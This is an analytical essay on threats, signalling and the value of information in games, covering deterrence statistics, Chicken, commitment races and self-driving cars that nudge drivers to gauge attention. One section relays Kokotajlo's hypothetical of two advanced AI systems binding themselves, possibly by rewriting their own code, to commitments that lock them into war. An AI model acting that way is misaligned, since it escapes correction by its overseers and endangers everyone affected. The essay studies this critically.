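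It is often hard to tell from a historical case whether an action's direct effect or the information it conveyed was decisive. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Western powers supplied the city by air until the Soviets lifted the blockade the following spring. Kilgour and Zagare see the unforeseen resistance as a signal of commitment that led the Soviets to reconsider. George and Smoke emphasise that the airlift worked far better than anyone had expected, so the West never had to choose between leaving Berlin and giving up its plans for a West German state. On their account, the planes would have defeated the blockade even if the Soviets had drawn no conclusion about Western resolve. Similarly, the escorts at Quemoy were evidence that the United States would act, and they also helped get food and ammunition to the garrison.

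### The threats that historians can count

Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third state threatened to defend the victim. They judged that the defender's threat succeeded in 34 of them, or 59%. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed an earlier version of the list, which contained 51 of the same cases. They accepted only 10 as genuine attempts at deterrence and counted at most two of those as successes. They rejected most of the others because they found too little evidence that the challenger seriously intended to attack or that the defender seriously intended to fight.

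Lebow and Stein thought that these failures showed the limits of rational deterrence, and attributed them to psychological biases that lead leaders to ignore warnings in a crisis. Fearon's explanation is that states usually avoid confrontations they expect to lose, so only a state that badly wants the prize will challenge a defender who seems likely to fight. Such a challenger has already taken resistance into account, so a further threat is unlikely to deter it. An opportunist challenges a defender who seems weak, and may back down at the first sign of resistance.

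An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two defenders each face 100 potential challengers, 80 opportunistic and 20 determined, and both defenders threaten to fight whenever they are challenged. Everyone expects the first defender to resist, so the opportunists leave it alone. Everyone expects the second to give way, so all 100 challenge it, and the opportunists withdraw when they hear its threat.

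| | Defender expected to resist | Defender expected to give way |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 20 | 100 |
| Challengers who withdraw after the threat | 5 | 80 |
| Apparent success rate of threats | 25% | 80% |
| Attacks | 15 | 20 |

The first defender suffers fewer attacks, but a historian who looked only at crises would conclude that its threats rarely worked, because the 80 opportunists it deterred never started a crisis. Setting aside cases in which the threats were less believable would have left Lebow and Stein mainly with crises like the first defender's.

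Fearon illustrates the argument with two German decisions. In 1903 Germany was using gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts and did not expect the United States to interfere. Theodore Roosevelt massed warships in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings. Historians still dispute whether he was prepared to fight, but Germany accepted arbitration. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, although he seems to have thought there was about an even chance that Russia would intervene. After Russia mobilised, he had little doubt that it would intervene, but he did not back down.

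Bethmann Hollweg thought British intervention less likely and discounted Britain's early hints. Yet after a clearer warning on 29 July, he cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint. This came too late to have much effect, but his reaction fits Fearon's claim that a threat from an unexpected opponent can have more influence, even if it is less believable.

Fearon chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so although they fit it, they can't show how often selection explains the results. Slantchev's theory explains the Venezuelan dispute differently, since Roosevelt's fleet would have made a war harder for Germany to win whatever Roosevelt intended. Lebow and Stein's low count may also partly reflect how they decided which cases were genuine. A challenger that gives up early may never draw up the war plans that would convince a historian it was serious, so requiring such evidence excludes successes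 more often than failures. That could lower the count even if states did not choose their opponents carefully.

The two sides also had no agreed way to count crises that ended in a bargain. Britain and France averted war at Munich in 1938 by letting Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Huth and Russett define deterrence as having failed if the defender makes substantial concessions under threat of force. Lebow and Stein at first found two attempts at deterrence in the Munich crisis, one of them a partial success, but later combined them into a single failure. Huth and Russett count the Berlin blockade as a success for deterrence, while Levy lists it among George and Smoke's failures. The Soviets challenged the Western position but did not take the city.

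A challenger can misread the results of its own probes. If it has tested only the defenders it thought were weak, their concessions tell it little about the rest. In 1958 Beijing shelled Quemoy, which the American defense treaty with Taiwan left out, but did not attack Taiwan itself. A Hoover Institution commentary claims that the bombardment would not have happened if the treaty had covered the offshore islands. Nobody can test that claim, but if it is right, a firmer American promise would have prevented the crisis, and historians would have had no deterrence success to count.

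## Games in which seeing the response hurts the threatener

A challenger who interprets every probe correctly can still be worse off because she can see the result. Free information never hurts someone deciding alone, but in a game the other players may act differently because they know she will look, and she may not be able to ignore what they then do.

The game of Chicken is a simple example of this. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each must either swerve or dare (drive straight on). Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1.

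Suppose Anna and Ben play, and neither can see the other's choice in time to react. In one equilibrium, each dares half the time. Swerving (half of 3 plus half of 1) and daring (half of 4) are then both worth 2 on average, so neither player gains by changing. Now suppose Ben can throw his steering wheel out of the window, and Anna sees him do it. She can then get 1 by swerving or 0 by daring, so she swerves and he gets 4. If he knows beforehand that she will see what he does, he will always throw the wheel out, and her payoff falls from 2 to 1.

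Anna loses because Ben knows that she will see his move. If she could watch him in secret, he would go on daring half the time, and she would do the opposite of whatever he did, for an average payoff of 2.5. Ben does not have to be certain that she can see. If he thinks the chance is above one in four, daring is his best choice whatever she would do without seeing him. If she knows this, she swerves and gets 1 even when she cannot see his move.

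The threatener in the two-stage game is in a similar position. With a harm of 3, she gets −0.5 because a target who looks ahead defies her. Suppose a deputy deals with the target and doesn't tell her the target's response until she has decided whether to press the larger demand. She won't risk pressing it without knowing the response, so a soft target can safely concede, and she gets 0.5.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from economics in which two firms make the same product. If the firms choose their output simultaneously, they earn the same profit. If one firm sees the other's output before choosing its own, it earns less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that production is free and the price is 12 minus total output. When the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. A leader who knows that the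 follower will see its output produces 6 instead, and the follower's best reply is 3, which earns the follower only 9. The follower could produce 4 anyway to punish the leader, but it would then earn 8, so the leader has no reason to believe that it would.

| Player who might look | Cannot see | Sees in secret | Known to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna in Chicken | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Threatener with a harm of 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
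| Follower in the market | 16 | 16 | 9 |

Secret information is worth nothing to the follower because she can already predict that the leader will produce 4.

### Measuring the value of information in a game

In a game, the value of information can depend on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. Chicken has another equilibrium in which Anna always dares and Ben always swerves, and a third with the roles reversed. If Ben knows that Anna will see his choice, her payoff is 3 lower than in the equilibrium where she always dares, but no lower than in the one where she always swerves. Bertschinger and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by starting from one equilibrium and changing the information only slightly.

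They describe a source of information by its error rates, which they collect in a list θ. A player's expected payoff V depends on these rates because everyone's equilibrium behaviour does. So does the amount of information f, which they usually measure in bits. If δθ is a small change in the error rates, the value of information for that change is

(grad V · δθ) / (grad f · δθ),

where grad V and grad f give the rates at which payoff and information change with each error rate. The result is in units of payoff per bit, and it is negative when the change raises one quantity and lowers the other.

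By this definition, information can have a negative value even for a lone decision-maker. In one of their examples, a player can play safe for a payoff of 0 or gamble, which gains her 1 in a good state and loses her 2 in a bad one. The states are equally likely, and she sees a signal that is wrong in 17% of bad states and 22% of good ones. If she gambles only when the signal is favourable, she makes 0.22 on average, and the signal carries 0.289 bits. If the error rates were 10% and 32% instead, she would make 0.24 and the signal would carry only 0.278 bits, a gain of about 1.8 units of payoff per bit lost.

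This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, because the second signal is not the first with noise added. It produces fewer of the errors that lose her 2 and more of the errors that lose her 1, much as Anna's hint and her explicit threat at the cinema led to different mistakes about Ben. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that such changes exist unless payoff and information rise fastest in exactly the same direction, which is rare. Their general result also holds for someone playing alone, so we learn less about games from it than it might seem. They suggest asking instead how many of the possible changes have a negative value, and which of them anyone could make.

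A player can gain from pure noise, which happens only in games. In a simplified market from the economist Kyle Bagwell, a leader can expand or hold back, and a follower gets a payoff of 4 if she cannot see his choice but 2 if she sees it perfectly. If neither player randomises, even the slightest noise in what she sees restores her payoff to 4. She expects him to hold back, so she dismisses any sign of expansion as an error, and he gains nothing by expanding.

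The game also has equilibria in which the players randomise, and these change gradually as the noise increases. Bertschinger and colleagues found that some reduction in the signal's capacity would benefit both players in the family of equilibria that favours the leader most, whatever the error rates, but that no reduction would benefit both in the neighbouring family. A regulator deciding whether to make a market more transparent would therefore need to know how the firms were currently behaving.

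Information can also hurt everyone when it concerns a fact rather than another player's move. Suppose 4,000 commuters choose between two routes, and each takes 65 minutes when the traffic divides equally. A shortcut between the routes is open on one day in ten, but nobody tries it because nobody knows when it is open. If everybody knew, they would all take it on the days it was open, crowd the same two roads and need 84 minutes. The average journey would rise from 65 minutes to 66.9. A commuter who was the only one to know would finish in about 44 minutes on those days. She loses because the others know too, whether or not they know that she does.

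Bidders at an auction may even choose to learn less. Brinkman, Wellman and Page (2014), in *Signal Structure and Strategic Information Acquisition*, consider two companies bidding for land that may contain oil and gas. Each company can survey for one resource, and each learns which survey its rival chose but not what it found. Suppose the land is worth 1 if it has both resources and nothing otherwise, each resource is present with probability one half, and each survey is right 70% of the time. The companies know more between them if one surveys for oil and the other for gas, but each then expects a profit of 0.030, compared with 0.036 if both survey for oil, with the higher profit coming at the seller's expense.

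There is also an equilibrium in which neither company looks at a free survey. If only one did, its rival could bid as though the survey had been favourable, and the informed company would make no profit. Brinkman and colleagues conclude that the value of information alone is a poor guide to what players in a game should find out.

### Commitment races

Since the driver who visibly commits first gets 4 and the one who sees the commitment gets 1, each has a reason to commit before learning anything about the other. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls the result a commitment race. He expects it among agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone created their present options by bullying them. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat unless they are worried about their reputations.

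We can use Chicken to estimate how much both players lose when they race to commit. Suppose Anna and Ben must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to throw away the steering wheel at once or wait and watch. If both wait, they play the ordinary game, which is worth 2 to each. If both throw the wheel away, they crash. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each throws it away two thirds of the time. Compared with a game in which neither can remove the wheel, they crash in 47% of games instead of 25%, and their average payoff falls from 2 to 1.33.

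A commitment influences only those who learn of it while they are still free to choose, so Kokotajlo's "first" does not refer to clock time. Two parties can commit years apart and still end up in conflict. He imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they eventually meet, their resolutions lock them into a war.

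The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard definitions of a fair bargain, and they can differ a good deal. Suppose two systems must divide 10 units, but one of them has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so it gives each 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the system that can use all 10 units gets 6.67 and the other gets 3.33. Each system could hold out for the solution that favours it and regard the other as the aggressor.

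Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may fail to foresee this and choose a better commitment, because a race to commit takes away the time to think. Each agent does better by committing sooner, even though all of them would do better if they all learned more first. He answers the objection that people seldom get into such fights by saying that people can't bind themselves very well. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't commit to it. An AI system might be able to commit itself by altering its own code. But Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a large one.

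One proposed remedy is deliberate ignorance. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days the author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster. Deliberate ignorance protects Anna from Ben's trick with the steering wheel, but if both drivers refuse to look at what the other is doing, neither will know when to swerve to avoid a crash.

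### Refusing at random

A target can also look at the threat and respond in a way that makes it unprofitable for the threatener. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and AI, proposed a rule for doing this that lets the target sometimes give in.

Suppose a threatener demands a share of 10 units, and her target either accepts the rest or refuses, in which case neither gets anything. If she knows that he will accept anything, she can demand 9. If he instead refuses every offer below 5, anyone who knows this and wants a deal will offer him 5. But he will then get nothing from someone who insists on keeping 6, whether out of stubbornness or because she thinks it fair.

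Under the rule, he accepts low offers just rarely enough that she does better by offering an equal split. An offer of 4, for example, leaves her 6 if he accepts. He accepts it with a probability just under 5/6, so she expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, the amount she would get for certain from an equal split. In general, he accepts an offer of x below 5 with a probability just under 5/(10 − x).

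| Offer to the target | Threatener's demand | Chance that he accepts (just under) | Her average (just under) | His average (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Always accepts | Exactly 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 |

The target's rule is to respond in the same way however early or firmly the threatener committed to her demand, so she gains nothing by committing first. But once she has offered 4, he gives up 4 whenever he refuses. The rule therefore deters her only if she knows about it beforehand and believes he will keep to it, and the same problem of credibility arises in military crises.

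In Chicken, if the fair outcome is for both drivers to swerve, the target should swerve for a committed driver just under three quarters of the time, which gives the committed driver an average payoff of just under 3. If a crash gave each driver −100 instead of 0, the target would need to refuse to swerve only about one time in a hundred, because the risk of a crash would do more to deter the other driver from committing.

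The rule also hides the target's type. If every type follows it, the threatener can't be sure whether the target will accept an offer of 4, and the response has an entropy of 0.65 bits. But all types refuse equally often, so the response carries no information about the target's type. The uncertainty comes entirely from the target's randomizing, whereas in the earlier example with fixed breaking points it was all uncertainty about the target. A single response reveals little even if the types differ somewhat. If soft targets accepted 5/6 of the time and firm ones half the time, and the two were equally common, one response would reveal only 0.09 bits about the type, though a threatener who could repeat the demand many times would eventually tell them apart.

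### Objections to the rule

The two sides may disagree about what is fair. If the threatener sincerely believes that she deserves 6, she sees the target's refusals as extortion, and together they lose an average of 1.67 of the 10 units. Supporters of the rule reply that small disagreements do little damage, since the target would accept a demand for 5.5 about 91% of the time. With the two AI systems, a demand for 6.67 would still succeed almost three times in four, which is much better than certain war. This reply is convincing for simple divisions, where most people have similar ideas of fairness. In a complicated negotiation, those ideas may differ widely, and a target who adjusts his idea of fairness after every failed deal gives others a reason to exaggerate theirs.

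It is also unclear which demands the rule should cover. One standard definition of a threat is a declared intention to do something that would hurt both the target and the threatener. By that definition, the target's own promise to refuse 4 is a threat. Supporters often ask instead whether someone would carry out the act even if it had no effect on the target's behaviour. A landlord who would evict a tenant anyway, to make room for one who pays, is not making a threat, so the tenant should pay. But the target's promise is a threat by this test too, because he gains nothing by refusing 4 unless it changes what people offer him. Supporters can reply that he is holding out only for a fair share, but that brings back the disagreement about fairness.

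The test is also hard for the target to apply. A driver should swerve for a boulder that rolled onto the road by chance, because swerving does not make future rockfalls more likely. He should be less willing to swerve if someone pushed it there because she expected drivers to swerve. A company can use the same tactic by sending out staff with no authority to change its terms. Supporters say that the target should respond to the person who arranged the obstacle, but the target may not be able to tell whether anyone did.

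Some threateners will not adapt to the target's rule. Suppose that all threateners would offer him 4 if he accepted everything. Under the rule, those who adapt offer him 5, while the rest still offer 4, and he averages 3.3 from them. He comes out ahead only if more than 40% adapt. The threatener could also adopt a rule of always demanding 6 and wait for the target to adapt. Supporters of the target's rule point out that she would average less than 5 against a target who follows it. That gives her a reason to change if she cares about her average and has not already bound herself, but a target who loses by refusing her likewise has a reason to change.

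The target also needs to know what the threatener stands to gain, and refusing can hurt him much more than it hurts her. In the two-stage game, she loses 0.5 by threatening a harm of 14 and gains 2 if he concedes, so the threat is unprofitable only if he concedes less than a quarter of the time. A soft target who followed this rule would lose about 11 on average each time she threatened him, instead of the 2 he loses by conceding. Ignoring the larger demand, he would gain from the rule only if it deterred more than 82% of threateners. A firm target, who loses 12 by conceding, would gain if it deterred just over 11%. If the rule deterred a share between 11% and 82%, only firm targets would have a reason to adopt it. Since it deters threateners only if they know who follows it, they could then tell firm targets from soft ones before threatening anyone.

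## A car that nudges a driver to learn whether she is paying attention

In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, gave the name dual control to the engineering problem of controlling a system whose characteristics are unknown at the start while learning how it behaves. Each action steers the system as well as current knowledge allows, and the system's reaction shows how to steer it better later. For example, someone driving a hired car on an icy morning might brake hard on an empty street to find out how far it slides. If she always braked gently, the ride would be smoother, but she wouldn't learn how much grip the car has, so controlling the car well now can conflict with learning about it.

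Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming can in principle find the best balance. The method works backwards from the end of the task and finds the best action at each step for every belief the controller might hold. But if a controller has ten possible actions and the system can react to each in three ways, there are more than 10²⁹ possible histories after 20 steps. Few of these histories lead to exactly the same belief, so there are almost as many beliefs to plan for.

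Engineers therefore approximate, often by using passive estimation, in which the controller updates its estimate from whatever it happens to observe and acts on that estimate, without choosing actions in order to learn more. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a self-driving car that instead acts to learn about the driver of the next car.

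### How the car plans a nudge

The driver's type is either attentive or distracted. The car can measure her position and speed but not her type. A nudge towards her lane works like a mild threat, because it makes a collision more likely unless somebody gives way.

The algorithm starts with a probability that the driver is attentive and a model of how an attentive or distracted driver would respond. Sadigh and colleagues assume that a driver tends to choose the actions that score best on her reward function, which covers things such as keeping to the road, making progress and avoiding other cars. They estimated the weights from people's driving in a simulator, then lowered the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. In the model, actions that score worse for a type of driver are exponentially less likely, so each movement is evidence about which type she is.

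The car then looks for the sequence of actions with the largest expected information gain. It calculates how a small change to its plan would shift the best response of each driver type, and adjusts the plan to make the responses more revealing. It carries out the first action, observes the driver, updates the belief and plans again.

A car that cared only about information would drive badly, so the full reward for each step is

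H(before) − H(after) + λ × (driving reward),

where H is the entropy of the belief and the driving reward covers the car's ordinary goals, including avoiding collisions. A large λ makes the car drive normally, and a small one makes it experiment more. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by trial.

Suppose the car starts with equal probabilities that the driver is attentive or distracted, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. An attentive driver brakes in response to a nudge with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2, perhaps because she was slowing down anyway. Overall, she brakes 55% of the time. If she brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises to 0.45/0.55, or 82%, and 0.68 bits of uncertainty remain. If she doesn't, that probability falls to 0.05/0.45, or 11%, and 0.50 bits remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.60 bits, so the expected information gain is about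 0.40 bits. If the car stayed in its lane, and an attentive driver braked with probability 0.3 and a distracted one with probability 0.2, the expected gain would be only 0.01 bits.

The car learns less from each nudge as it becomes more certain of the driver's type. If her reactions depend only on her type, a second nudge after she has braked once yields 0.26 bits, and a third after she has braked twice yields 0.08. If each nudge lowers the driving term by 0.2, the car will nudge twice and then stop.

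With a small enough λ, the car would nudge the driver even if it had no use for the information, such as when it planned to stay in its lane for the next ten miles. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the driver's state is not the end goal. They claim that their method estimates it better, but not that it strikes a better overall balance.

### Three scenarios and eight drivers

Sadigh and colleagues compared an active car, which used the full reward, with a passive one that only avoided collisions and updated its belief from what it observed.

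| Scenario | Passive car | Active car's probe | Attentive driver | Distracted driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side on a highway | Keeps to its lane | Nudges into her lane | Slows down or speeds up to avoid it | Holds her speed |
| In front of her on a highway | Drives straight on | Brakes slightly | Slows and keeps her distance | Gets too close |
| At an intersection | Waits | Inches forward | Slows or stops | Drives on |

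Nobody programmed these manoeuvres individually. The planner arrived at each of them because it would make the two types of driver behave differently.

In simulation, the active car estimated the driver's attentiveness more accurately than the passive car in every scenario. The passive car sometimes classified a distracted driver as attentive, or the reverse. The test was favourable to the method because the simulated drivers followed the same model that the car used to interpret them.

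The user study was a better test. Eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26 used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional driving simulator. Each drove with both the active and the passive car, once while paying attention to the road and once while playing a game on a phone. Sadigh and colleagues varied the order and recorded the car's estimate of the probability that the driver was attentive throughout each drive.

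The active car assigned a higher probability to "attentive" than the passive car did when drivers were attentive, and a lower probability when they were distracted. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but Sadigh and colleagues show their size only in graphs. The two averages they report, 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, combine the active and passive cars. We can therefore tell from them that the cars' estimates tended in the right direction, but we can't tell how much the probing helped.

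The test statistics are very large for a study of eight people, probably because the analysis used many readings from each drive. Those readings provide a lot of evidence about these eight drivers but little about older or less experienced ones. The participants also knew whether they were supposed to be attentive, and an instruction to watch the road may produce more consistent driving than ordinary attention does.

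*Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a longer article by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), reports that active probing also made the car more efficient. In that work, the car could try to influence the other driver as well as gather information. At an intersection, for example, it could reverse slightly to get her to go first.

### If the driver knows about the test

The driver in the model knows the car's next moves in advance and chooses her best response to them. But she doesn't consider what the car will infer from that response, so she is like the target who ignores the second stage of the threat game.

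A driver who did consider it might have a reason to seem distracted. In the user study, the car was more careful with distracted drivers. It moved back into its own lane after nudging into theirs, and at the intersection it stopped and even backed up to make room for them. An attentive driver in a hurry could therefore get the car out of her way by holding her speed and pretending not to notice it, just as a soft target can profit by imitating a firm one.

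If half the attentive drivers who would have braked bluffed instead, the probability that an attentive driver brakes would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and the nudge would yield 0.05 bits of information instead of 0.40. Bluffing is risky because the car might not retreat in time, but it is safer the better the car's reputation for avoiding collisions.

A driver who meets one such car is unlikely to work this out in the second or two she has to react. Drivers who meet them every day could learn it from experience without understanding the algorithm, but the eight participants had little time to do so.

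### When the nudge wakes the driver

Sadigh and colleagues also assume that the driver's hidden state stays the same throughout the interaction. They recognise that a probe might change it, for example by making a defensive driver more aggressive. When the hidden state is attention, a more obvious possibility is that a distracted driver looks up from her phone because the car drifts into her lane.

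Suppose the nudge alerts half of the distracted drivers, who then brake as often as attentive ones. Distracted drivers as a group now brake with probability 0.55 (the average of 0.9 and 0.2).

| | Nudge alerts nobody | Nudge alerts half of distracted drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers attentive after the nudge | 50% | 75% |
| Information about her attention before the nudge | 0.40 bits | 0.12 bits |
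| Information about her attention after the nudge | 0.40 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Chance that she is attentive now if she brakes | 82% | 93% |
| Chance that she is attentive now if she doesn't | 11% | 27% |

A car that ignored this effect would underestimate how attentive she now is, whether or not she braked, so it would be too cautious about merging in front of her immediately. But it would overestimate how attentive she had been before the nudge. If she brakes, it would estimate an 82% chance that she was already attentive, when the correct figure is 62%. This error matters if she is likely to go back to her phone a minute later.

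The nudge's direct effect may matter more than the information it provides, because alerting a distracted driver makes the road safer even if the car learns nothing about her. If safety is the aim, though, a horn or a flash of the headlights might alert her without bringing the cars closer together.

Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues built such an effect into their model in *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*. In the model, a partly automated car occasionally needs its driver to identify an object on the road. The car can also ask her a question when it doesn't need the answer, either to measure her attention or to raise it.

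They tested this in an online game with 39 people, who identified objects for a simulated car and sometimes did arithmetic at the same time. When the arithmetic was on the screen, the players took 364 milliseconds longer to identify objects and made more mistakes. They answered a necessary question 154 milliseconds (7%) faster during the arithmetic if the car had asked an unnecessary one about the previous object, ten seconds earlier. Without the arithmetic, the extra question made no significant difference, presumably because the players were already paying attention.

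Pant and colleagues used the results to build a model in which the driver's attention can rise or fall after each question. In simulations, a policy for choosing when to ask raised the rate of correct answers by about 5.4%. The experiment supports the idea that a probe can change attention, but a question on a screen is much gentler than a car moving into one's lane, and a player at home is in no danger of crashing.

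### Risk and consent

The nudge is most dangerous for distracted drivers, the ones it is meant to identify. They keep going where an attentive driver would make room, so the car has to detect the lack of response and retreat in time. Even if a driver brakes, in the example above there is an 18% chance that she is distracted and slowed down for some other reason. A car that merged whenever the driver braked would sometimes pull in front of someone who had not seen it.

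Sadigh and colleagues include the driving reward partly for safety, but it is one term in a weighted sum, so a large expected information gain can outweigh a small increase in collision risk. They call safe exploration crucially important and leave it for future work.

They also had not tested whether people would accept being probed, and they warn that people might not always react well. Their participants had agreed to an experiment, but a driver on a public road has not, and she may never know that the car was testing her. By contrast, someone who buys or hires a car, like the person in Pant's study, can learn about its questions and perhaps turn them off.

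One defence of the method is that human drivers do the same thing. Sadigh and colleagues begin their paper with a driver who edges towards the next lane to see whether someone will let her in, and few people would expect her to ask permission first. However, a company with thousands of cars could repeat the test far more often than any individual driver could. This would save its passengers time, but people in the other cars would share the risk.

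### Probing only while it is useful

Much of the work since 2025 has tried to limit how often a car probes. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a car that switches between simpler controllers and a dual controller, which can probe other drivers but requires a lot of computation. In one simulated highway merge, the car accelerated briefly to see how the other driver would respond, then merged in front. The dual controller ran for only 8.6% of the manoeuvre. Controllers that did not seek information merged behind the other car because their predictions of its driver's behaviour remained uncertain.

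*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) reports a similar burst of acceleration 0.8 seconds into a merge. The car briefly departs from its preferred course, but once the other driver yields, it can plan on the assumption that she is cautious. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) also applies dual control to merging, with the car updating its estimate of other drivers' intentions throughout the manoeuvre.

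Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, use the same measure of uncertainty to decide how much to probe and how much room to leave. They define clarity as 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the car's estimate of a driver's character, so clarity approaches 1 as the estimate becomes more precise. A penalty that shrinks as clarity rises gives the planner a reason to probe. They prove that, apart from errors in the planner's calculations, the driving performance it gives up for information is at most proportional to the remaining uncertainty (1 minus clarity).

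The safety margin also depends on v. The car bases it on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes it predicts, and requires more room when its estimate of the driver is less certain. If v falls from 1 to 0.25, the extra margin shrinks by three quarters. The planner can still breach the margin, but it incurs a penalty.

This car succeeded in 94.6% of 500 simulated merges and collided in 1.2%. Wang and colleagues' own version of the 2018 Sadigh method succeeded in 86.6% and collided in 3.0%. The comparison may understate what the older method can do, because their version hardly seems to have probed. It used less than a tenth of the new method's control effort and gained about a third as much information. A more recent dual controller came much closer, with 92.6% success and seven collisions, compared with six for this car.

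Wang and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed, in 2,880 simulated runs across merging and intersections.

| Version of the controller | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its best estimate as certain | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Probes, but without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
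| Full method | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

Probing without the adaptive margin led to more than twice as many collisions as the full method. A fixed margin led to the fewest collisions, but manoeuvres were slower and succeeded less often. The case for probing therefore depends on how much one values speed and completed merges relative to avoiding crashes.

These simulations involved one other car at a time, and its driver's character stayed the same throughout. They don't show what happens when a nudge makes an inattentive driver alert or provokes her.

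### Separating influence from observation

Some recent methods use the same action to influence people and learn about them, which can make the response harder to interpret. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) gives a car one objective that combines reducing its uncertainty about the other driver with steering the interaction towards a cooperative outcome. When the two cars reach an intersection together, the car makes small forward movements. The other driver takes these as a sign that it is committed to crossing first, so she yields.

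A driver who yields may have been cooperative all along, or she may have been aggressive and backed down. In Chakravarty's merging example, the car first assigns more probability to "aggressive" after its probe, then shifts to "neutral" and finally to "cooperative" as the driver gives way. Chakravarty and colleagues describe this shift both as a better estimate of her intention and as a change in it. The difference hardly matters for completing the merge, but it would matter if the car expected her to yield next time without being pushed.

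The car succeeded in 96% of 500 simulated merges and 94% of 500 intersection crossings. An earlier method that probed first and then used the information to influence the driver succeeded in 82% of merges and 78% of crossings. The simulated drivers reacted predictably to probes, which favours any method that relies on their reactions. In dense, fast traffic the car had little room for a useful probe, and it sometimes misjudged aggressive drivers and crashed.

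*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that creates situations in which a person's next choice reveals her goal. These are "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things. In the paper's cooking task, a robot helps someone prepare one of 30 meals without knowing which. If both a salad and a stew are still possible, the robot helps gather the ingredients they share and leaves the next step to the person. She then puts the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which shows which meal she is making.

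The simulated recipes required 18.7 steps on average. Ghose's robot and its partner took an average of 0.70 steps more than required, compared with 7.02 more when the robot used a version of Sadigh's information-gain method adapted to cooking. That method favoured actions that changed the robot's belief quickly, even when they didn't help with the meal. In a demonstration with a real robot, it led the robot to fetch an onion when the human was making a smoothie. Ghose's robot chose actions that suited many meals, so they were seldom wasted even if its current guess was wrong. The simulated partners followed recipes without making mistakes or changing their minds, and one of the researchers played the human in the real demonstrations.

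Ghose and colleagues also tested the idea in a game of hide-and-seek, where the hider has a reason to keep his destination secret. One robot seeker moved towards the hider whenever it saw him. He often noticed and tried to evade it, and because the seeker treated those movements as part of his route, its estimate of his destination became inaccurate.

The paper's seeker appears just long enough to drive the hider towards a place where the possible routes diverge, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. In trials with real robots, it caught a hider controlled by a researcher in an average of 27 time steps. A seeker that always closed in took 24 steps longer, and one that explored at random took 39 steps longer.

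The method works because the hider returns to his original route as soon as he thinks nobody is watching. In the simulations this was part of his program, and in the real trials the researcher followed one of the routes the seeker already knew. A hider who realised why the seeker had disappeared could take a false turn at the junction.

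## Programs that learn about other players while steering them

The probing car started with a model of how each type of driver would respond to a nudge. A program steering unfamiliar players toward a particular outcome may have no such model and may not know what any outcome is worth to them. It can find out only by offering incentives and watching what they do.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) gives this task to a program called a mediator. The mediator is given the rules of the game and a desired outcome, but not the players' payoffs. It can promise payments and recommend actions, and after each round it observes only what the players did. It also labels each round so that players know which incentives apply.

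Yorulmaz and Başar assume only that each player is a no-regret learner, so the players don't need to work out an equilibrium. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned in total by always playing the single strategy that was best in hindsight. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, as it does for many standard learning algorithms.

### Finding an indifference point

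Suppose a delivery company's software sends each van down either the high street or the ring road, and the high street is worth 35p more per trip to the company. The city wants the vans on the ring road but knows only that this difference is between 0 and £1. If the city pays the company for each trip on the ring road, that route becomes the better choice once the payment exceeds 35p. The payment that makes the company indifferent therefore reveals how much it prefers the high street, just as a penalty can reveal a target's breaking point.

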